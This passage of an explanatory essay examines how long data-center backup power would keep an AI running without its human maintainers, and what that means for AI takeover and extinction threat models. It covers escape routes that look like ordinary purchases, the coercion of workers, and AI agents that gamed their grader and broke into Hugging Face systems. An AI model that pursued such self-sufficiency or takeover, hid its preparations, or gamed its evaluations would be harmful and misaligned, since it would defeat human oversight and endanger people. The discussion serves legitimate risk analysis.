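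The plans are much bigger. In February, Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (2026) reported that companies planned to build 56 gigawatts of their own power for 46 US data centers, about 30% of all planned capacity. Nearly three-quarters of the equipment would burn natural gas. By July, the tracker behind those figures listed 59 data centers with about 90 gigawatts. Another tracker, which counts only projects with on-site power as the main supply, listed 12 projects with 10.6 gigawatts.

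Sources disagree about how much of this will be built. Holbrook and colleagues count binding equipment orders for 75 gigawatts, but the energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that much of the announced capacity would never be built.

Operators seem to talk more about relying less on the grid than about giving up diesel. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 86% of data-center executives called the ability to run separately from the grid during an outage an important competitive advantage, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Data Center Executives Say Islanding Important*. More than 70% expected on-site or nearby generation to reduce their reliance on the grid within five years.

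In *Evolution of Data Center Onsite Power Use*, a paper from the generator maker Cummins, Scroggins (2024) says operators are reconsidering their generators because of climate goals and a shortage of grid power. But that shortage can also increase diesel use. In *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use*, Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026) warn that generators now kept for emergencies could start running routinely. They work for Inlyte Energy, an energy-storage company that would benefit if data centers chose batteries instead.

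Many gas plants may also become backup. Vantage has said it will replace VA2's turbines once the utility can supply the site, and Holbrook and colleagues describe other projects that plan to keep their generators as backup after they connect to the grid. A site that kept both its gas plant and its diesels would have two independent fuel supplies, which would protect it better against a long outage than either alone.

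## What short backup power implies for AI that depends on people

If backup power lasts only days, an AI system that lost the people who maintain its hardware would soon stop. Some writers on AI risk conclude that a capable AI would have a strong reason to keep those people alive. The argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI runs on servers in data centers.
2. The servers need electricity.
3. People have to operate and repair the electricity supply.
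4. An AI that lost those people would therefore soon stop.
5. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them, so it has reason not to cause that loss until it can manage without people.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. The AI would lose the people who run the power plants, replace broken parts and manufacture the replacements. According to the post, processors last about five to seven years, and new ones come from one of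 the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the knowledge behind that supply chain exists only in engineers' heads.

Chips would therefore limit an AI within years, but electricity would limit it much sooner.

### If everyone disappears at once

The engineering evidence best supports the third and fourth steps when the loss of people is sudden and complete. The grid would probably fail within about a day to a week, and a well-maintained site with 48 hours of fuel would then run for two days at full load. The AI would stop three to nine days after the people disappeared.

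Backup power could last much longer at a lower load. A company needs 100 megawatts to serve millions of users or train a new model, but an AI that only has to keep itself running needs far less. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 processors draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can power about six racks and their cooling. Those racks hold more than 400 processors, enough to run many copies of a large language model. At that load, the same fuel would last about half a year if it stayed usable and no shared fault stopped the engines.

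If the AI also had copies at hundreds of other sites, the longest-lasting site would matter more than the average one, although the copies would probably lose contact as communication networks lost power.

Half a year is far too short to rebuild the chip industry. It might be long enough to find another source of electricity, but only if the AI has robots or people to do the physical work. Without them, it cannot connect a fuel hose or move a solar panel, so a smaller load only delays the loss of power.

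### An AI that doesn't plan ahead

The fifth step is about goals, so evidence about generators cannot settle it. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument assumes the AI has long-term goals, and adds that an AI without them would also have less reason to seek power and kill everyone. It still considers a form of murder-suicide possible, since some people choose to destroy others and themselves.

An AI could also cause a disaster without thinking that far ahead. One reply to the post on the forum LessWrong describes a scenario in which an AI takes over computers and power systems, does enormous damage, and discovers too late that it needs people to do maintenance.

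AI systems have already shown a milder kind of shortsightedness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a capability test at OpenAI that involved roughly 1,200 AI agents. The agents put much of their effort into working out how the grading software worked and how to trick or alter it. About 700 of them also helped break into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was nowhere near a threat to human survival, but it shows that AI systems can do real harm in pursuit of a narrow, short-term aim. An AI's dependence on people gives no protection if it acts this way.

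A farsighted AI could also misjudge its own backup, because a flaw like the one in the London site's controls can go unnoticed even when generator tests succeed.

### Preparing in advance

Some commenters at AI Impacts and on LessWrong say that the post overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce its dependence on people. Some argue that an AI capable of killing everyone at once would already have made itself independent. Others suggest that it could store supplies, shut down in an orderly way, run a few machines on solar power or keep some people working for it.

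AI Impacts anticipated part of this, arguing that an AI might work out how to do everything itself, but that unless it practiced first, it would be risking its future on untested skills. People would also notice an AI practicing chip manufacturing or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

That answer is convincing for chips but less so for backup power, because the useful preparations look like ordinary purchases. A larger tank, fuel without biodiesel, automatic oil top-up and a more reliable starting system also protect a site against storms. For commercial reasons, Crusoe already runs servers on solar panels and second-hand batteries. An AI that helped to plan a data center could recommend any of these openly. A full rehearsal would be harder to explain, since few owners would agree to leave a working site without staff for a year.

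Stored supplies also have limits. Suppose a solar-powered site had to run for ten years, or 87,600 hours. At a mean time to failure of 13,500 hours, each inverter in use would need six or seven replacements. Each battery, at 10,000 to 20,000 hours, would need four to nine. Spare parts also age on the shelf, and a person or machine would have to install them.

The fuel would last longer if the AI shut down in an orderly way and then ran for only an hour a day than if it ran at a steady low load. The full tank at the 100-megawatt site can supply 1 megawatt for about 4,180 hours, which is more than 11 years at an hour a day, so the fuel would go bad before it ran out. Ordinary road diesel might last a year and low-sulfur heating oil about three. Daily starts would disable only three or four of the 48 engines a year at the failure rate of a well-maintained fleet, but the starter batteries would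 wear out within a few years. One to three years of daily runs is a reasonable guess. A small controller would have to stay on all the time to start each run.

A 1-megawatt site running on solar power would need neither the grid nor diesel, but without repairs it would probably still fail within about two years. A smaller system running a single server would have fewer parts to break, and the AI could choose the best equipment for it from a much larger collection. But it would still need robots or people to replace broken parts.

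### Keeping people at work

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, argues in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that an AI that already controlled society would have little need to get rid of the people who keep it running. Cotra accepts the core of the dependence argument, that AI would bring itself down if it killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient. AI is self-sufficient in this sense if the systems and the infrastructure they control could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died. But Cotra considers it plausible that AI could take over the world and hold robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. It could become self-sufficient later, partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs.

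As The Sociable reports, a 2025 study of extinction risk by the research organization RAND also lists the ability to survive without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. The other three are the aim of causing it, access to key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. It cites the Netherlands in 1940, where nine million people surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. The comparison leaves out the German ground invasion, which had begun four days earlier, but it does show that an invader can take control of a country while killing a small share of its people. The group adds that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges for money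 to hire the workers it needed.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which AI systems take control long before they exterminate humanity. Two AI systems declare themselves the new government and win a global war with the help of a minority of people, including employees of a robotics company. The AI systems keep the survivors comfortable while they build a large fleet of robots, and kill them once the robots can run the economy. The story isn't evidence that such events are likely, but it is consistent with every step of the dependence argument, which implies only that the AI systems would need robots to replace human workers before killing everyone.

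Backup power matters very little in any of these cases. If people still operate the grid, drive the fuel trucks and change the oil, the site's batteries and generators only have to cover ordinary outages.

AI Impacts considers coercion difficult because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, and those people are spread around the world. The difficulty depends on how many people the AI needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

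Powering a single 1-megawatt site takes far fewer people than the tens of millions in Cotra's guess. A dozen or so people with the right skills, stored fuel and spare parts could probably keep it powered for years, but they could not make new processors. Most of the people in Cotra's guess must therefore do something other than keep the power on where AI runs.

### Two forecasts of self-sufficiency

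In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, took the opposing side in the Asterisk debate. Lee puts the chance of such a population within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is about 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

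Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and thinks these are not very useful yet mostly because their software is poor. If that is right, better AI would make the existing machines much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. Even after somebody builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects that producing the hundred million or billion cheap, repairable ones an economy would need will take another 10 to 20 years.

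Lee's favorite example is Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years ago they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

They also disagree about practical know-how. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks in place. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that kind of work because automating it is profitable, and future systems to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error. Cotra also allows that very advanced AI might do without large robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology.

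Both forecasts are personal judgments. Lee bases his on how slowly physical products have progressed in the past, which is a good guide as long as people do the engineering but a poorer one if AI takes over much of that work, as Cotra expects.

The milestone is also very demanding, since it includes mining quartz, making chips and growing indefinitely. An AI could learn to keep its electricity on long before it could do all of that. Lee says an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, because it could constantly repair or replace them. A small data center needs far fewer bodies. Lee's 50-year median is therefore not an estimate of how long AI will depend on people for power.

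Lee accepts that an AI could direct people who wear cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them. Cotra suggests that a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions because the work is scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site for the 1% of tasks its machines can't do.

### What robots can do in data centers now

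The trials with the most published detail are Meta's. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, describes several machines:

- Two robots with two arms each have been learning to swap network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision.
- A single robotic arm turns servers off and on again.
- Robots at a site in Ohio reseat components, which means taking them out and pushing them back in to restore the connection.

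One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80% of the workload in some jobs. But Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots cannot do the dense cabling that GB300 systems require. Its older inventory robots have trouble with corners and loose cables, and their grayscale cameras cannot distinguish green status lights from red ones. Staff must carry some of these robots between buildings. The head of a robotics company told WIRED that the industry had seen many demonstrations but "no provable working solution."

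Elsewhere, robots mostly watch or carry things, or are still only planned. Four-legged robots patrol some sites, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment* reports on a video of Google's tests. Humanoid Guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment* describes an order of 30 humanoid robots for a campus in Michigan and a plan to reach 143, but gives no results.

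Robots do better where engineers can arrange the work around them. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Foxconn use specialized robots for important steps in assembling GB300 racks. A factory can present each part in the same position every time, but a data-hall technician has to work around whatever is already there.

Designers could apply the same idea to the data center itself. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers sites in space, where technicians can't easily visit, and proposes specialized machines instead of one all-purpose humanoid. Servers would come in cartridges that a simple mechanism could swap, and robotic arms would replace power units and batteries. At least two arms should be able to reach each critical part, or one arm should be able to move the other, so that repairs can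 continue if an arm breaks. The basic layout doesn't require weightlessness, so a company could build a site on the ground this way without waiting for good humanoid robots.

The reported robot trials did not include work on engines, fuel tanks or UPS batteries. Today's robots might help an unattended site keep more of its servers working, but they would not extend its electricity supply. If the generators started running at full load on the day the staff left, even a robot that could make every repair would add almost nothing to their running time, because the fuel would run out first. Such a robot would help more if the run began five years later, when engine failures would be the limit. To keep the power on for much longer, robots would have to fetch fuel or maintain a solar plant.

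### Stopping and restarting

A power failure stops an AI without erasing it. Its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, remain on the storage drives. Hard disks usually hold data for years without power, and magnetic tape can hold it for decades. Solid-state drives are less dependable because the electric charge that represents the data slowly leaks away. Since companies keep copies in several places, the weights of a large model would very probably outlast the diesel supply.

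An AI cannot restart itself if every computer that runs it is off. Something else has to restore the power, clear any lockouts on the batteries and generators, and start the servers. If no people are left, only automatic controls and robots could do this. A solar site could restart each morning until its equipment wore out, but a diesel site with empty tanks would stay off.

If people survive, they can restart the AI, and they may want to if they depend on it for medicine, logistics or repairing the grid. That weakens the fourth and fifth steps for disasters short of extinction. An AI that expected survivors to switch it back on might accept months without power. But the survivors might refuse, especially if they knew the AI had caused the disaster.

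Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, study this kind of dependence in a mathematical model of evolution. Random shocks hit all the AI systems that share the same software or infrastructure, and people restore some of them afterward. If the AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, the human population never dwindles to zero in the model. When there are fewer people, they restore fewer AI systems, so shocks shrink the AI population and reduce the harm it can do.

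If human restoration stops completely, the next shock eliminates the AI. With a shock probability of *p* in each AI generation and *M* AI generations per human generation, the chance that this happens within one human generation is at least:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

If each of 50 AI generations has a 2% chance of a shock, the chance of at least one shock is about 64%. Lo and Zhao use the 2% figure in some of their examples, and the 50 generations are only for illustration. An unattended diesel site would fare worse, because it is certain to lose power eventually.

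The protection can disappear once AI systems can restore themselves. If they can also grow fast enough without human help, the human population may decline to zero, depending on how much of the AI's activity still benefits people. Unlike AI Impacts' argument, the model does not require an AI to foresee its own dependence, because the protection comes from natural selection over many generations. The model is therefore no reassurance about a single sudden act that kills the people and leaves the AI to run out of power.
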